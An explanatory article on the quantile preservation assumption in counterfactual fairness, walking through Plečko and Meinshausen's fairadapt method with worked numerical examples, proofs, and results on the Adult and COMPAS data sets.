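# The quantile preservation assumption in counterfactual fairness

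## Counterfactual fairness and claims that link two worlds

Counterfactual fairness is a criterion for judging predictions about people, such as how well an applicant will do at university. A prediction satisfies it if the applicant would have received the same prediction had a protected attribute, such as her sex or race, been different. A protected attribute is a characteristic that should not unfairly affect a decision. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed the criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness* for machine learning in areas such as lending, insurance, hiring and policing, where training data may record past discrimination and a system that fits the data well may repeat it.

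Applying counterfactual fairness requires a comparison that no data set contains, because the records show each applicant only as a woman or as a man. Any statement about the grades a woman would have had as a man therefore needs an assumption that links her actual grades to her counterfactual ones. Quantile preservation is one such assumption.

### A small causal model

Plečko, Bennett and Meinshausen (2021), in *fairadapt*, explain their software for fair data processing with an example about university admission. A simplified version runs as follows. An admissions office wants to predict each applicant's later success, Y. Its records hold the applicant's sex, A (0 for women, 1 for men), education, E, in the form of school grades, and score on an admissions test, T. Sex affects education and the test score, education also affects the test score, and success depends on education and the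 test score. Drawn as arrows, this gives a causal graph:

A → E, A → T, E → T, E → Y, T → Y

The variables with an arrow into T, namely A and E, are the direct causes of T.

A structural causal model puts equations behind the arrows. It gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and an unobserved noise term, which covers everything else that makes one person's value differ from another's: talent, effort, a bad night before the test. With invented numbers, the equations for education and the test might be

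E = 60 + 6A + N₁

T = 10 + 0.5E + 5A + N₂

where the noise terms N₁ and N₂ average zero and are independent of sex and of each other. Men in this imaginary world end up with six more points of education than women with the same noise. They then get five more points on the test, on top of what the better education earns them.

A do-intervention, written do(A = a), sets A to the value a and leaves the other equations unchanged. Under do(A = 1), everyone in the model is male. The potential outcome E(1) is the value E would take for a given person under do(A = 1). For a man, this is his actual grade, but for a woman it is unobserved.

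Intervening to set a variable to some value generally differs from selecting the people who already have that value, because a common cause may affect both the variable and its supposed effect. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard contrast between a randomised trial, which breaks the variable's link to such a common cause, and observation, which does not. In the admission example, nothing in the graph causes sex, so the distribution of grades among actual men is also the distribution that would result if everyone were male.

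One may doubt that anyone could carry out do(A = 1) when A is sex. Kusner and colleagues treat the intervention as an idealisation that stands for a set of narrower changes, which may each be feasible even if nobody could make them all at once. For instance, experiments that randomise the names on job applications change one aspect of race, namely how employers perceive it.

### The definition and its three steps

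Let X stand for the observed features other than A (here E and T), Ŷ for the prediction, and Ŷ(a) for the prediction a person would receive under do(A = a). Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every x and a,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for all y and for every value a′ that A can take. In words: take a person with features x and attribute a. Her prediction must have the same distribution whether A keeps the value a or takes the value a′ instead.

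The left-hand side concerns the actual world. Kusner and colleagues follow the causal framework of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and use his three-step procedure for the right-hand side. For example, a woman might have an education grade of 64 and a test score of 45.

1. Abduction: infer the noise from what the records show. Her N₁ is 64 − 60 = 4, and her N₂ is 45 − 10 − 32 = 3.
2. Action: replace the equation for A with A = 1.
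3. Prediction: recompute everything downstream of A with the same noise. Her education becomes 60 + 6 + 4 = 70, and her test score becomes 10 + 35 + 5 + 3 = 53.

Suppose the office predicts success by averaging the two scores. The woman gets 54.5, and as a man she would have got 61.5, so the rule is not counterfactually fair, even though sex is not one of its inputs. Leaving out the protected attribute, a policy known as fairness through unawareness, fails here because the attribute affects the remaining features. A rule that adds the two noise terms gives her 7 in both worlds, so it is counterfactually fair. But the office has to use her sex to apply this rule, since it can only recover N₁ as E − 60 − 6A.

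Kusner and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a car insurer. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more likely than anyone else to have accidents. If the relations are linear, an accident forecast fitted to car colour alone is unfair, but including race in the fit makes it fair, because the coefficient on race cancels race's effect on the choice of colour.

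The records often don't determine the noise exactly. Abduction then gives a probability distribution over its possible values, which is why the definition compares distributions rather than single numbers. Kusner and colleagues also state a stricter version, in which the two predictions must be equal with probability one. The two versions coincide when the features and the noise fully determine the prediction. Kusner and colleagues' main example uses survey data on 21,790 law students to predict first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance-exam scores, with race and sex as protected attributes. One of their models posits a hidden variable, the student's "knowledge", and estimates its distribution for each student. Another uses additive equations like those above and calculates a single value for each noise term by subtracting the effects of race and sex.

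The typical prediction error (root mean squared error) was 0.873 for a model with access to every feature, 0.929 for the model built on hidden knowledge and 0.918 for the additive one. Making the predictions fair reduced accuracy somewhat, and the additive model's stronger assumptions recovered a little of the loss. These figures are not evidence that either set of equations is correct, because each fair predictor was built on the assumption that its own equations hold.

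Counterfactual fairness compares one person across two worlds, which is easy to confuse with comparing two people who have the same record. A man with a grade of 64 and a test score of 45 has N₁ = −2 and N₂ = −2. The rule that adds up the noise gives him −4, against 7 for the woman with identical scores. Someone comparing the two records might well call that discrimination. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence and show that sex or race can have a non-zero average effect on predictions among people with equal features even when the predictor is counterfactually fair, because equal features in different groups correspond to unequal noise.

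### Demographic parity

A much simpler criterion is demographic parity, under which the predictions must have the same distribution in every group:

P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′)

Checking it requires only predictions and group labels, not a causal model. In the example, the rule that adds up the noise terms passes, but the averaging rule fails because its mean prediction is 50 for women and 57 for men.

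The two criteria agree so far, but a small change to the rule makes them disagree. Suppose the office keeps the noise-sum rule for women and reverses its sign for men. If the noise is symmetric around zero, the predictions still have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. But counterfactual fairness fails, because the woman who gets 7 would have got −7 as a man. Being male would lower the prediction for every woman with a positive sum and raise it for every woman with a negative sum.

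No sensible office would adopt such a rule, but it illustrates a worry that Kusner and colleagues raise about any criterion that only equates the results of do(A = a) and do(A = a′) across the population. Because such a criterion constrains an average, it would allow strong discrimination against half of the individuals and in favour of the other half. Researchers dispute how far the two criteria differ once contrived rules are excluded. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the criteria are basically equivalent, but Silva (2024) denies this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*.

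### Single-world and cross-world claims

The reversed rule satisfies parity because parity concerns only distributions. The cumulative distribution function F of a variable V describes its distribution by giving, for each value v, the share of people at or below it: F(v) = P(V ≤ v). The quantile function describes the same distribution in reverse, giving for each share p the smallest value v at which F(v) reaches p. If the noise in education follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8, then F(64) among women is about 0.69, so the woman in the example is at the 0.69 quantile of women's grades.

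A single-world claim is about the distribution of variables under one intervention at a time. An example is "If everyone were male, education grades would average 66." Subtracting the corresponding average for women, 60, still gives a single-world claim. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) treats a question as single-world if it splits into sub-questions that each involve a single intervention.

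The claim "This woman's grade would have been 70 had she been male" does not split in that way because it concerns the joint distribution of the same person's values under different interventions, here E(0) and E(1). This makes it a cross-world claim. A joint distribution that has two given distributions as its margins is called a coupling of the two, and a given pair usually has many couplings.

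Wu and Wang illustrate the gap with two imaginary groups of patients. In each group, 40 percent would survive without treatment and 60 percent with it. In the first group, the treatment saves 20 percent of the patients and harms nobody. In the second, it saves 50 percent and kills 30 percent who would otherwise have lived. Even a perfect randomised trial would find the same survival rates in both groups, so it could not tell them apart. *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* (2026) extends the point to forecasts of a person's unseen outcome. Two populations can share both margins, and so produce identical data, while the expected unseen outcome for someone with a given record differs between them.

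Counterfactual fairness is a cross-world claim, as the right-hand side of its formula shows. That expression conditions on the features a person had with A = a and gives the distribution of the prediction she would have received with A = a′. Evaluating it requires using information about a person in one world to infer her prediction in the other.

In *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, Plečko and Meinshausen (2019) call the formula single-world in their own setting, where a person's observed values determine the noise exactly, and cross-world in that of Kusner and colleagues, where the noise stays random. Calling it single-world presupposes that a person has the same noise in both worlds. That is already a cross-world assumption, so their account differs mostly in terminology.

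### Pearl's three levels

The distinction fits into a wider classification by Pearl (2018), who sorts questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* and holds that answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one.

| Level | Question in the admission example | Fairness criterion at this level |
|---|---|---|
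| Association | How do the test scores of women and men differ? | Demographic parity |
| Intervention | What distribution of test scores would result if everyone were male? | Equal distributions of predictions under do(A = 0) and do(A = 1) |
| Counterfactuals | What would this woman have scored had she been male? | Counterfactual fairness |

The placement of the criteria follows Silva for the first and third rows and Wu and Wang for the second and third. Controlled experiments reach only the second level. As Pearl remarks, nobody can re-run a drug trial on the patients who took the drug to see how they would have fared without it. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) makes the same point with a patient, Alice, who did not take aspirin. A trial can establish what percentage of patients recover with aspirin, but a treatment that works well on average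 may still make Alice worse.

One response is to confine fairness to the first two levels. Loftus and colleagues object that any non-trivial statement about fairness to an individual, rather than an average over a group, requires a cross-world model.

In the worked example, the equations linked the two worlds. With sex set to male and the woman's N₁ kept at 4, they gave a grade of 70. A real admissions office has data and perhaps an agreed graph, but not the equations, which Kusner and colleagues themselves describe as in general unfalsifiable. Without them, the office knows how men's grades spread around 66 but cannot tell which of those grades the woman would have received.

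Plečko and Meinshausen fill the gap with the quantile preservation assumption (QPA), under which a do-intervention on A leaves a person's conditional quantile unchanged. A person's conditional quantile for a variable is her rank on it, from 0 to 1, among people with the same values of its direct causes. If QPA holds, a woman with better grades than 60 percent of women would have had better grades than 60 percent of men had she been male.

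## How preserving quantiles produces a person's counterfactual values

Plečko and Meinshausen state the quantile preservation assumption for a structural causal model in which every variable V other than A has the form

V = g(D, U)

where D stands for the direct causes of V and U is a noise term with a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Each variable has its own function g, which increases with U, and its own noise term. Under these conditions U is the person's conditional quantile.

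In the preprint of 2019, QPA is a single sentence: the conditional quantiles U remain unchanged under do(A = a). In the journal version of 2020, Plečko and Meinshausen describe a projection to a "fair twin" instead. The fair twin is the same person with A set to a baseline value, here 0. For every variable except A and the resolving variables, the twin's value v′ satisfies

P(V ≤ v′ | D = d′) = P(V ≤ v | D = d)

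where v and d are the person's actual values and v′ and d′ are the twin's. Both probabilities describe the observed population, so an analyst with enough data can estimate them and solve for v′. QPA adds the claim that v′ is the value this person would really have had.

Resolving variables are variables that A affects in a way the analyst judges acceptable. The twin keeps the person's actual values of these variables, but the ranks of those values usually change, since the same grade may be high in one group and middling in another. The journal version therefore exempts resolving variables from the assumption.

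### What the method needs besides equal ranks

The method starts from a causal graph, which Plečko and Meinshausen take as known. The graph determines which variables change with A, namely its descendants, which A affects directly or through other variables. It also determines the order in which to change them and which people to compare each person with. For instance, the arrow from education to the test score means that a woman's test rank is her rank among women with the same education. Without that arrow, it would be her rank among all women.

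A must have no causes in the graph, so that data on each group can stand in for a do-intervention, as in the admission example. This condition excludes attributes such as socio-economic status, which has causes of its own. Careless sampling can violate the condition even for sex. In the Adult data set, a standard set of income records for 48,842 people, women are more likely than men to be in their early twenties and more likely to be black. Plečko and Meinshausen attribute these differences to how the sample was collected. To restore the condition, they kept only the white people and drew men at random until the ages of the two sexes matched, which left 26,052 records.

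The noise terms must be independent of each other, so no unrecorded factor can affect more than one variable. Independence justifies ranking a person only among people with the same direct causes, because nothing else in the records then bears on the noise. Plečko and Meinshausen consider this requirement the biggest limitation of their method. They add that it is not hard to construct cases where a hidden common cause makes the method fail to remove discrimination.

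The variables must also be continuous, so that each value corresponds to exactly one rank. Each value of a yes-or-no variable covers a range of ranks, which makes the counterfactual value partly random.

Finally, each equation must increase in a single noise term, because otherwise a person's noise value would not give their rank. If a higher noise value meant better grades for women but worse grades for men, a woman near the top of the women's grades who kept her noise value would end up near the bottom of the men's. Plečko and Meinshausen treat the increasing form as a convenience, since any continuous model can be rewritten that way. But the rewriting preserves only the distributions within each world and may change how those distributions are linked.

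Later versions of Plečko and colleagues' fairadapt software relax two of these conditions. They allow A to have causes, and they allow noise terms to be correlated. For example, if the noise in the test score is correlated with the noise in the final admission score, the software ranks an applicant's final score among people of the same sex, education and test score, even if sex has no direct effect on the final score. Sex is relevant because, among people with the same education and test score, it carries information about the noise in the test. The software still cannot handle a hidden common cause of A and a variable it directly affects, and can return an error in that case.

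### One variable

The simplest case is a single variable X with no direct cause other than A. Let F₁ be the cumulative distribution function of X among people with A = 1, and F₀ the one among people with A = 0. A person with A = 1 and X = x has the rank F₁(x). The quantile function F₀⁻¹ turns this rank back into a value in the other group:

x′ = F₀⁻¹(F₁(x))

If X follows a normal distribution in both groups, with means μ₀ and μ₁ and standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, the map becomes

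x′ = μ₀ + σ₀ (x − μ₁) / σ₁

so a person stays the same number of standard deviations above or below the group's mean.

When the standard deviations are equal, the map adds the difference between the means. The equations in the admission example did this when they turned a woman's grade of 64 into 70. Plečko and Meinshausen note that keeping a person's rank is the same as keeping her noise whenever the noise is additive. When the standard deviations differ, the map also widens or narrows the differences between people.

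### Several variables

With more than one variable, a change in education alters the group of people with whom to compare the person's test score. Plečko and Meinshausen therefore work through the graph from causes to effects:

1. Set A to 0 for everyone.
2. Leave the resolving variables, and all variables that A does not affect, at their actual values.
3. Take the remaining descendants of A one at a time, each after its direct causes. For each variable, find the person's rank among people with the same actual direct causes. Then read off the value at that rank among people whose direct causes equal the person's new values.

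If several orders respect the arrows, they all give the same result.

The numbers in this example are invented. Education E, in years, has a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 2 in the group with A = 0, and a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 1 in the group with A = 1. Given E, the test score T has a mean of 40 + 2E and a standard deviation of 10 in the group with A = 0, and a mean of 36 + 2E and a standard deviation of 5 in the group with A = 1. All these distributions are normal.

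Consider a person with A = 1, 13 years of education and a test score of 67. Her education is one standard deviation above her group's mean, at the 0.84 quantile. One standard deviation above the mean in the other group is 14 + 2 = 16 years.

For the test score, the comparison group is people with A = 1 and 13 years of education, whose mean is 36 + 26 = 62. Her score of 67 is again one standard deviation above the mean. The new comparison group is people with A = 0 and 16 years of education, whose mean is 40 + 32 = 72. One standard deviation above that mean is 82, so her counterfactual values are E = 16 and T = 82.

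The test score rises by 15 points. Three more years of education account for six of these, the higher starting level in the other group for four, and its wider spread for five. The wider spread lowers the counterfactual scores of people with low ranks. Someone with A = 1 who is two standard deviations below the mean on both variables has ten years of education and a test score of 46. This person's counterfactual education is still 14 − 4 = 10 years, but the counterfactual test score is 60 − 20 = 40, six points lower than the actual score, although average scores are higher in the group with A = 0.

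Because the ranks are conditional, the order of two people can also be reversed. Plečko and Meinshausen applied the method to COMPAS, a data set on people released on parole in Broward County, Florida, with race as the protected attribute and white people as the baseline. Of the few non-white men aged 30 whose results they show, one had 17 prior offences and no juvenile offences, and his fair twin has 13 prior offences. Another had 20 prior offences and two juvenile felonies, and his twin has 11 prior offences and no juvenile felonies. In the assumed graph, juvenile offences affect later ones. The second man's twin has a clean juvenile record, so the method takes his number of prior offences from the distribution for people with such a record, which probably explains why his count falls so much further. These variables are counts, so chance also affects the results to some extent.

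The same procedure changes the outcome Y in the training data, using the new education and test score. New applicants have no outcome yet, so only their features change. An office can train its predictor on either the original records or the changed ones, including the changed outcomes. Either way, it must apply the predictor to the changed records of new applicants. Plečko and Meinshausen found that the two options performed similarly in simulations.

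### Resolving variables

Kilbertus and colleagues introduced the idea of a resolving variable. Plečko and Meinshausen illustrate it with data on graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women often applied to departments with lower admission rates and therefore had a lower chance of admission overall. Someone who regards the choice of department as free may want to leave that difference uncorrected. The same variable can be resolving in one setting and not in another. Physical strength might be resolving when an employer hires for a physical job, but not when a college recruits students for an athletics programme.

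Suppose education is resolving in the invented example. The person keeps her 13 years of education, and the method changes only her test score. Her rank among people with A = 1 and 13 years of education is still 0.84. The new comparison group is people with A = 0 and 13 years of education, whose mean test score is 40 + 26 = 66, so her counterfactual test score is 66 + 10 = 76.

| | Education | Test score |
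|---|---|---|
| Actual values (A = 1) | 13 | 67 |
| Counterfactual values, no resolving variable | 16 | 82 |
| Counterfactual values, education resolving | 13 | 76 |
| Counterfactual values, test score resolving | 16 | 67 |

Thirteen years of education put her at the 0.84 quantile in her own group but only at the 0.31 quantile in the other. This mismatch does no harm if the noise terms are independent, but it does if an unrecorded talent raises both education and test scores. In that case, people with A = 1 and 13 years of education are mostly talented, while people with A = 0 and the same education mostly are not. Basing her new test score on the A = 0 group would lower it because of other people's lack of talent. Plečko and colleagues therefore require that a resolving variable share no hidden common cause with its direct effects.

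Resolving variables leave part of the difference between the groups in place. In simulated data on 500 university applicants, Plečko and colleagues found a gap of 0.70 between the mean final scores of women and men. Their method reduced it to 0.07 with no resolving variable and to 0.30 with the test score as a resolving variable. They leave it to social scientists who know the setting to decide which variables are resolving.

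If every direct cause of a variable is resolving, that variable also keeps its actual value, even if the analyst hasn't labelled it as resolving.

Sometimes neither label fits a variable. Plečko and Meinshausen give the example of using prior convictions to predict reoffending. Black people may have more convictions partly because the police watch them more closely. An analyst may want to remove this part of the difference and keep the rest. The proposed solution is to label arrows instead of variables. When the method computes the new number of convictions, it uses the changed value for the amount of policing but the person's actual race. The person's rank stays the same.

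### Estimating the ranks

The distributions were given in the example. A real office has to estimate each variable's whole distribution for every combination of its direct causes, which takes more data than estimating an average.

By default, fairadapt uses quantile regression forests, a method Meinshausen published in 2006. A forest consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts people into small sets with similar direct causes. To estimate the distribution of test scores for someone with 13 years of education, the method finds this person's set in each tree and pools the scores of its members. People who appear in many of these sets get more weight. The person's estimated rank is the weighted share of scores at or below her own. If A has no causes, the software fits the two groups separately, so the rank comes from one fit and the counterfactual value from the other.

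The package offers two alternatives. Linear quantile regression fits a straight line for each rank, such as the line below which 70 percent of test scores lie at every level of education. A neural network can fit curves, with a constraint that keeps the curves for different ranks from crossing. On 500 training and 500 test records, Plečko and colleagues found that the forest took about twice as long as the linear method, and the neural network about a hundred times as long as the forest.

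In simulations with 5,000 training records, Plečko and Meinshausen found that the linear method did well when the true relations were linear but left some of the group difference in place when they were nonlinear. They generally recommend the forest, but think the neural network may be best for small samples.

*Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) connects the recursive procedure to optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. For a single continuous variable, the map F₀⁻¹(F₁(x)) minimizes the total cost when the cost is, for example, the squared distance. The paper applies such one-variable maps in causal order, which gives explicit formulas. An analyst can apply the estimated maps to new people without recalculating them. Methods that transport all variables at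 once generally lack this advantage unless the distributions are normal.

Estimation errors affect both the rank and the value at that rank, and they carry over to later variables. Suppose the office estimates mean education in the group with A = 1 as 12.1 years instead of 12. The person with 13 years then appears to be 0.9 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1, and her counterfactual education is estimated at 15.8 years instead of 16. The 0.1-year error in the mean becomes a 0.2-year error in her counterfactual education because education varies twice as much in the other group. Even if the office estimates everything else correctly, her counterfactual test score falls from 82 to 81.6.

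Errors are likely to be larger where data are scarce, which happens at extreme ranks and when a resolving variable takes a value that is rare in the baseline group. In the example, 18 years of education is two standard deviations above the mean for A = 0 but six above the mean for A = 1. If education is resolving and the baseline is A = 1, practically no one in the baseline group has 18 years of education, so there is little data for estimating a new test score for a person with A = 0 and that much education.

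An incomplete graph can have a similar effect. Plečko and colleagues also ran the software on the simulated admission data with only the causal order of the variables, so it conditioned each variable on all earlier ones. The remaining gap in final scores was 0.006, compared with 0.07 when they used their graph. That graph had no arrow from sex to the final score, so conditioning on sex may have picked up a direct effect that the graph omitted.

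To check the fit, the package estimates the 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 quantiles of each variable and computes a loss on people left out of the fitting. For the 0.75 quantile, the loss is 0.75 for each unit by which the actual value exceeds the estimate and 0.25 for each unit by which it falls short. On average, the true quantile gives the smallest loss. The check doesn't go beyond the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles, so it reveals little about the extremes. It also tests only the distributions within the observed groups, so a good result is not evidence that a person would keep her rank.

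An analyst can gauge the effect of limited data by repeating the whole procedure on random resamples of the training records. Plečko and colleagues did this 50 times with 6,000 people from the COMPAS data and compared the resulting predictions for another 1,214 people. Among other things, they measured how much the sets of people above a given risk threshold overlapped and how often two people swapped places in the ranking.

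### The choice of baseline

The method moves everyone to the world of A = 0, but it could equally use A = 1. Plečko and Meinshausen call the choice somewhat arbitrary. For continuous variables, the choice doesn't affect which people count as equals, because the map between the groups can be reversed. In the example, a person with A = 1 and the values (13, 67) corresponds to a person with A = 0 and the values (16, 82) whichever world is used.

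The baseline does affect the scores the predictor receives for the two applicants. With A = 0 as the baseline, both have a test score of 82, and with A = 1 both have 67. If the university admits everyone whose changed score is at least 75, it admits both under the first baseline and neither under the second.

Plečko and Meinshausen make the same point about parole. White people in the data have a lower measured rate of reoffending, so a predictor that uses white people as the baseline forecasts fewer new offences overall. If some variables are discrete, the baseline also determines whose values are drawn at random, since members of the baseline group keep their actual values.

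The direction also matters for pay. Plečko and colleagues imagine that the US government wants to remove sex discrimination from its employees' salaries, using women as the baseline. For a 64-year-old man with a salary of 43,000 dollars, the software gives a counterfactual salary of about 36,200 dollars. Women's salaries stay the same. With men as the baseline, women's salaries would change and men's would not.

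Plečko and Meinshausen also propose a method without a single baseline. The analyst computes each person's values in both worlds and joins them into one record. In the example, both people get the record (16, 82, 13, 67). The analyst then trains two predictors on these records, one for the probability of success in the world of A = 0 and one for the world of A = 1, and averages the two probabilities. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, both people get 0.7. The equal weighting is a choice. If the office instead weighted the worlds by group size, and three quarters of applicants had A = 1, both people would get 0.65.

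## Which fairness guarantees need the assumption and which hold without it

Suppose an office uses any learning algorithm to train a predictor on changed records, then applies it to changed records. Plečko and Meinshausen prove that if the QPA is true, each person receives the same prediction under do(A = 0) as under do(A = 1). They call this cross-world guarantee strong counterfactual fairness. They also prove that the predictions have the same distribution under both interventions even if the QPA is false. They call this single-world guarantee population fairness.

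### Where the proof uses the assumption

The proof goes through the graph from causes to effects. Write V* for the changed value that the method computes for a variable V, and V(0) for the value the person would have under do(A = 0). The aim is to show that the two are equal for every variable. They are equal for A, which is 0 in both cases, and for the variables that A does not affect. Now take the next variable V, with the equation V = g(D, U), and suppose its direct causes D already match. Then

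V(0) = g(D(0), U) = g(D*, U) = V*

The first step uses the QPA. Under do(A = 0), the equation for V and the person's conditional quantile U both stay the same. The second step holds because the direct causes match, and the third describes what the method does. Once every variable matches, a person's changed record is the record she would have had under do(A = 0). In that world the method would not change that record, so the predictor receives the same input in both worlds.

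Without the QPA, the first step becomes V(0) = g(D(0), U′), where U′ is the person's conditional quantile in the other world and may differ from U. But U and U′ are both uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the direct causes, so V(0) and V* still have the same distribution. The rest of the argument then holds with "has the same distribution as" in place of "equals".

Education in the earlier invented example shows the difference. A person with A = 1 has 13 years of education, one standard deviation above her group's mean, and the method changes this to 16. Suppose that ranks reverse between the worlds, so that she would have had 12 years with A = 0. The method would have left those 12 years unchanged because A = 0 is the baseline, so her prediction uses 16 years in one world and 12 in the other. Yet the changed values in her group still have a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of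 2, the same as the values in the other group.

If the prediction is simply the changed number of years, one can calculate how far a person's two predictions lie apart on average:

| How ranks in the two worlds are related | Average difference between a person's two predictions | Difference between the groups' distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Same rank (QPA true) | 0 years | none |
| Unrelated ranks | about 2.3 years | none |
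| Reversed ranks | about 3.2 years | none |

An appendix to the preprint describes a predictor that uses people's conditional quantiles directly instead of changed values. The quantiles are independent of A, so the predictions satisfy demographic parity whether or not the assumption holds, but they are fair to individuals only if the quantiles would stay the same under the intervention.

### What the population guarantee requires

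With no resolving variables, population fairness amounts to demographic parity, because A has no causes in the graph.

This guarantee still requires the right graph and no hidden common causes. Suppose the assumed graph is A → E → T, where E is education and T is the test score, and an unrecorded talent raises both E and T. Among people with 13 years of education, those with A = 1 tend to be more talented than those with A = 0. Since the graph has no arrow from A to T, the method ranks both groups together, and the people with A = 1 tend to get high test ranks. When the method carries these ranks over to a higher level of education, people with A = 1 tend to end up with better test scores than people with A = 0, so parity fails. Ranking each person only within her own group would restore parity. The theorem also assumes that the office knows every distribution exactly, so with real data parity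 holds only approximately.

Under the population guarantee, A has no further effect on the distribution of predictions once the resolving variables are held fixed. The preprint sets these variables to some fixed value for everyone, which is a single-world condition, whereas the journal version keeps them at each person's actual values. For a woman moved to the world in which everyone is male, the journal version combines the grade she has as a woman with the test score she would have had as a man with that grade. Because this mixes two worlds, the journal's guarantee needs the further assumption that the noise in her actual grade is independent of the noise in her counterfactual test score.

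In simple graphs, the choice of resolving variables can lead to other well-known fairness criteria. If A affects a single feature X, X affects the outcome Y, and the analyst treats X as resolving, an ideal predictor satisfies calibration, meaning that among people with the same predicted probability, the outcome is equally frequent in both groups. If instead A affects Y, Y affects X, and the analyst accepts the outcomes as fair, a predictor based on X satisfies equality of odds, meaning that among people with the same true outcome, the predictions have the same distribution in both groups. In both cases the method leaves the data unchanged, so these results follow from the graph and don't require the QPA.

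The population guarantee can also hold for a predictor that few people would call fair. Plečko and Meinshausen give an example in which A affects two features, X and R, but only X affects the outcome. The analyst treats R as resolving and removes the effect of A from X. If the office then trains a predictor on R, the changed X and the original outcomes, the predictor uses R, which is correlated with A, to recover the effect of A that remains in the outcomes. One group then gets higher predictions because of a feature that has no influence on the outcome. Plečko and Meinshausen therefore propose that the gap between the groups' average predictions should also not exceed the gap that the resolving variables cause in the outcome, which is zero here. An ideal probability predictor satisfies this limit if the office changes the outcomes along with the features, or if it trains on original features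 and outcomes and then predicts from changed records.

### Changing a record twice

The journal version derives the individual guarantee in another way as well. A changed record already has A = 0, so changing it again has no effect. If FP is the change and z is a record, then

FP(FP(z)) = FP(z)

The map FP is idempotent, meaning that applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once, so the predictor gives a person's record z and her fair twin's record FP(z) the same prediction. Plečko and Meinshausen conclude that idempotence guarantees strong counterfactual fairness.

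But idempotence is a property of the algorithm, and many other algorithms have it. For example, another map could also leave everyone with A = 0 alone but reverse the ranks of everyone with A = 1. Applying this map twice also gives the same result as applying it once, and a predictor that uses it also gives each record and its twin the same prediction. Yet it turns the 13 years of education in the example into 12 instead of 16, and the two maps cannot both produce the education this person would have had. To conclude that a predictor that treats z and FP(z) alike also treats this person alike in both worlds, one must assume that FP(z) is the record she would have had, which is the QPA. The theorem in the journal version states this condition, so the argument from idempotence does not support the individual guarantee independently of the QPA.

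### Explanations for individuals

An office needs the QPA to tell a particular person how her record would have looked. Plečko and Meinshausen call this fair-twin inspection and suggest using it to help justify decisions to the people concerned. In the preprint's COMPAS example, the method changes the number of prior offences for the three men with no juvenile offences from 17 to 13, 8 to 5 and 4 to 3.

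If the QPA and the graph are correct, the second man would have had about five prior offences had he been white. He could then tell a parole board that his race accounts for about three of his eight prior offences.

If the QPA is false, five is still roughly the number of prior offences at the corresponding rank among white people with a similar record, and it is still the number the predictor used. But it is no longer the number this man would have had if he were white, which might be one or ten. We also couldn't say that race added more offences to the first man's record than to the second's. The average reduction over all non-white people would still be meaningful, because it is a single-world claim.

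Even that average depends on the causal graph. Plečko and Meinshausen acknowledge that readers may doubt whether the COMPAS data are free of hidden common causes.

### The experiments of 2019 and 2020

Plečko and Meinshausen compared fairadapt with other methods on two data sets that were standard at the time. With the 26,052 records they had kept from the Adult data, they predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, with sex as the protected attribute. With the COMPAS data, they predicted whether someone on parole would reoffend within two years. They randomly split each data set into 75 percent for training and 25 percent for testing, and repeated this 20 times. They treated no variables as resolving, because the other fairness methods all aimed at demographic parity.

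There were four comparison methods:

- a random forest with no fairness correction
- a random forest without the protected attribute
- reweighing, which gives training records different weights depending on group and outcome
- the reductions approach, which turns a limit on unfairness into a series of weighted prediction problems

The experiments compared methods on accuracy and the parity gap, the difference between the groups in the share of people with a positive prediction. On the Adult data, no method beat fairadapt on both measures. On the COMPAS data, reweighing did slightly better.

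The journal version adds a comparison with Silvia Chiappa's 2019 neural-network method, which removes the effect of A along chosen paths in the graph. Her method can handle some hidden common causes, but it needs a tuning parameter and became unstable at high values of it. This time, the work-related variables in the Adult data and the severity of the charge in COMPAS were resolving. Neither method was better on both accuracy and fairness. On one processor, fairadapt took 23 seconds for the Adult data and Chiappa's method took 396.

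These results show that the method can reduce group differences with a modest loss of accuracy. They are not evidence for or against the QPA, because accuracy and the parity gap depend only on the predictions, the actual outcomes and the actual groups. Suppose two populations have identical recorded data, but changing A would preserve everyone's rank in one and reverse the ranks in the other. The same software would produce the same predictions for both, with the same accuracy and parity gap.

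The software's accuracy depends on which map it uses. An office that reversed the ranks of everyone with A = 1 would give the strongest candidates in that group the weakest records, and would predict their outcomes badly. Accuracy is therefore a reason to preserve ranks in the algorithm, but the gain in accuracy shows only that a person's rank within her group helps predict her actual outcome.

Plečko and Meinshausen draw the line in the same place. They note that their results show population fairness even if the QPA is false.

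### The most accurate fair predictor

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, work out how much accuracy counterfactual fairness must cost. They assume that the noise is independent of A and that, for each value of A, the noise and the features determine each other. Every record then has exactly one counterpart in the other world, and a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if it gives both the same prediction. Let m(x, a) be the best prediction without any fairness constraint, and x′ the counterpart of x. The most accurate fair prediction is

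P(A = a) · m(x, a) + P(A = a′) · m(x′, a′)

This shows that the best weights for the two worlds, which the method without a single baseline left open, are the group sizes. In the earlier example, these weights gave 0.65 instead of 0.7.

Zhou and colleagues also calculate the minimum increase in prediction error from requiring counterfactual fairness. For squared error, it is the variance of A times the average squared difference between the expected outcomes of people with the same noise but different values of A. If every pair of counterparts had outcome probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, as in that example, and three quarters of people had A = 1, the increase would be 0.1875 × 0.2² = 0.0075. If half of people had A = 1, it would be 0.01. No counterfactually fair predictor can avoid this increase if A affects the outcome for people with the same noise.

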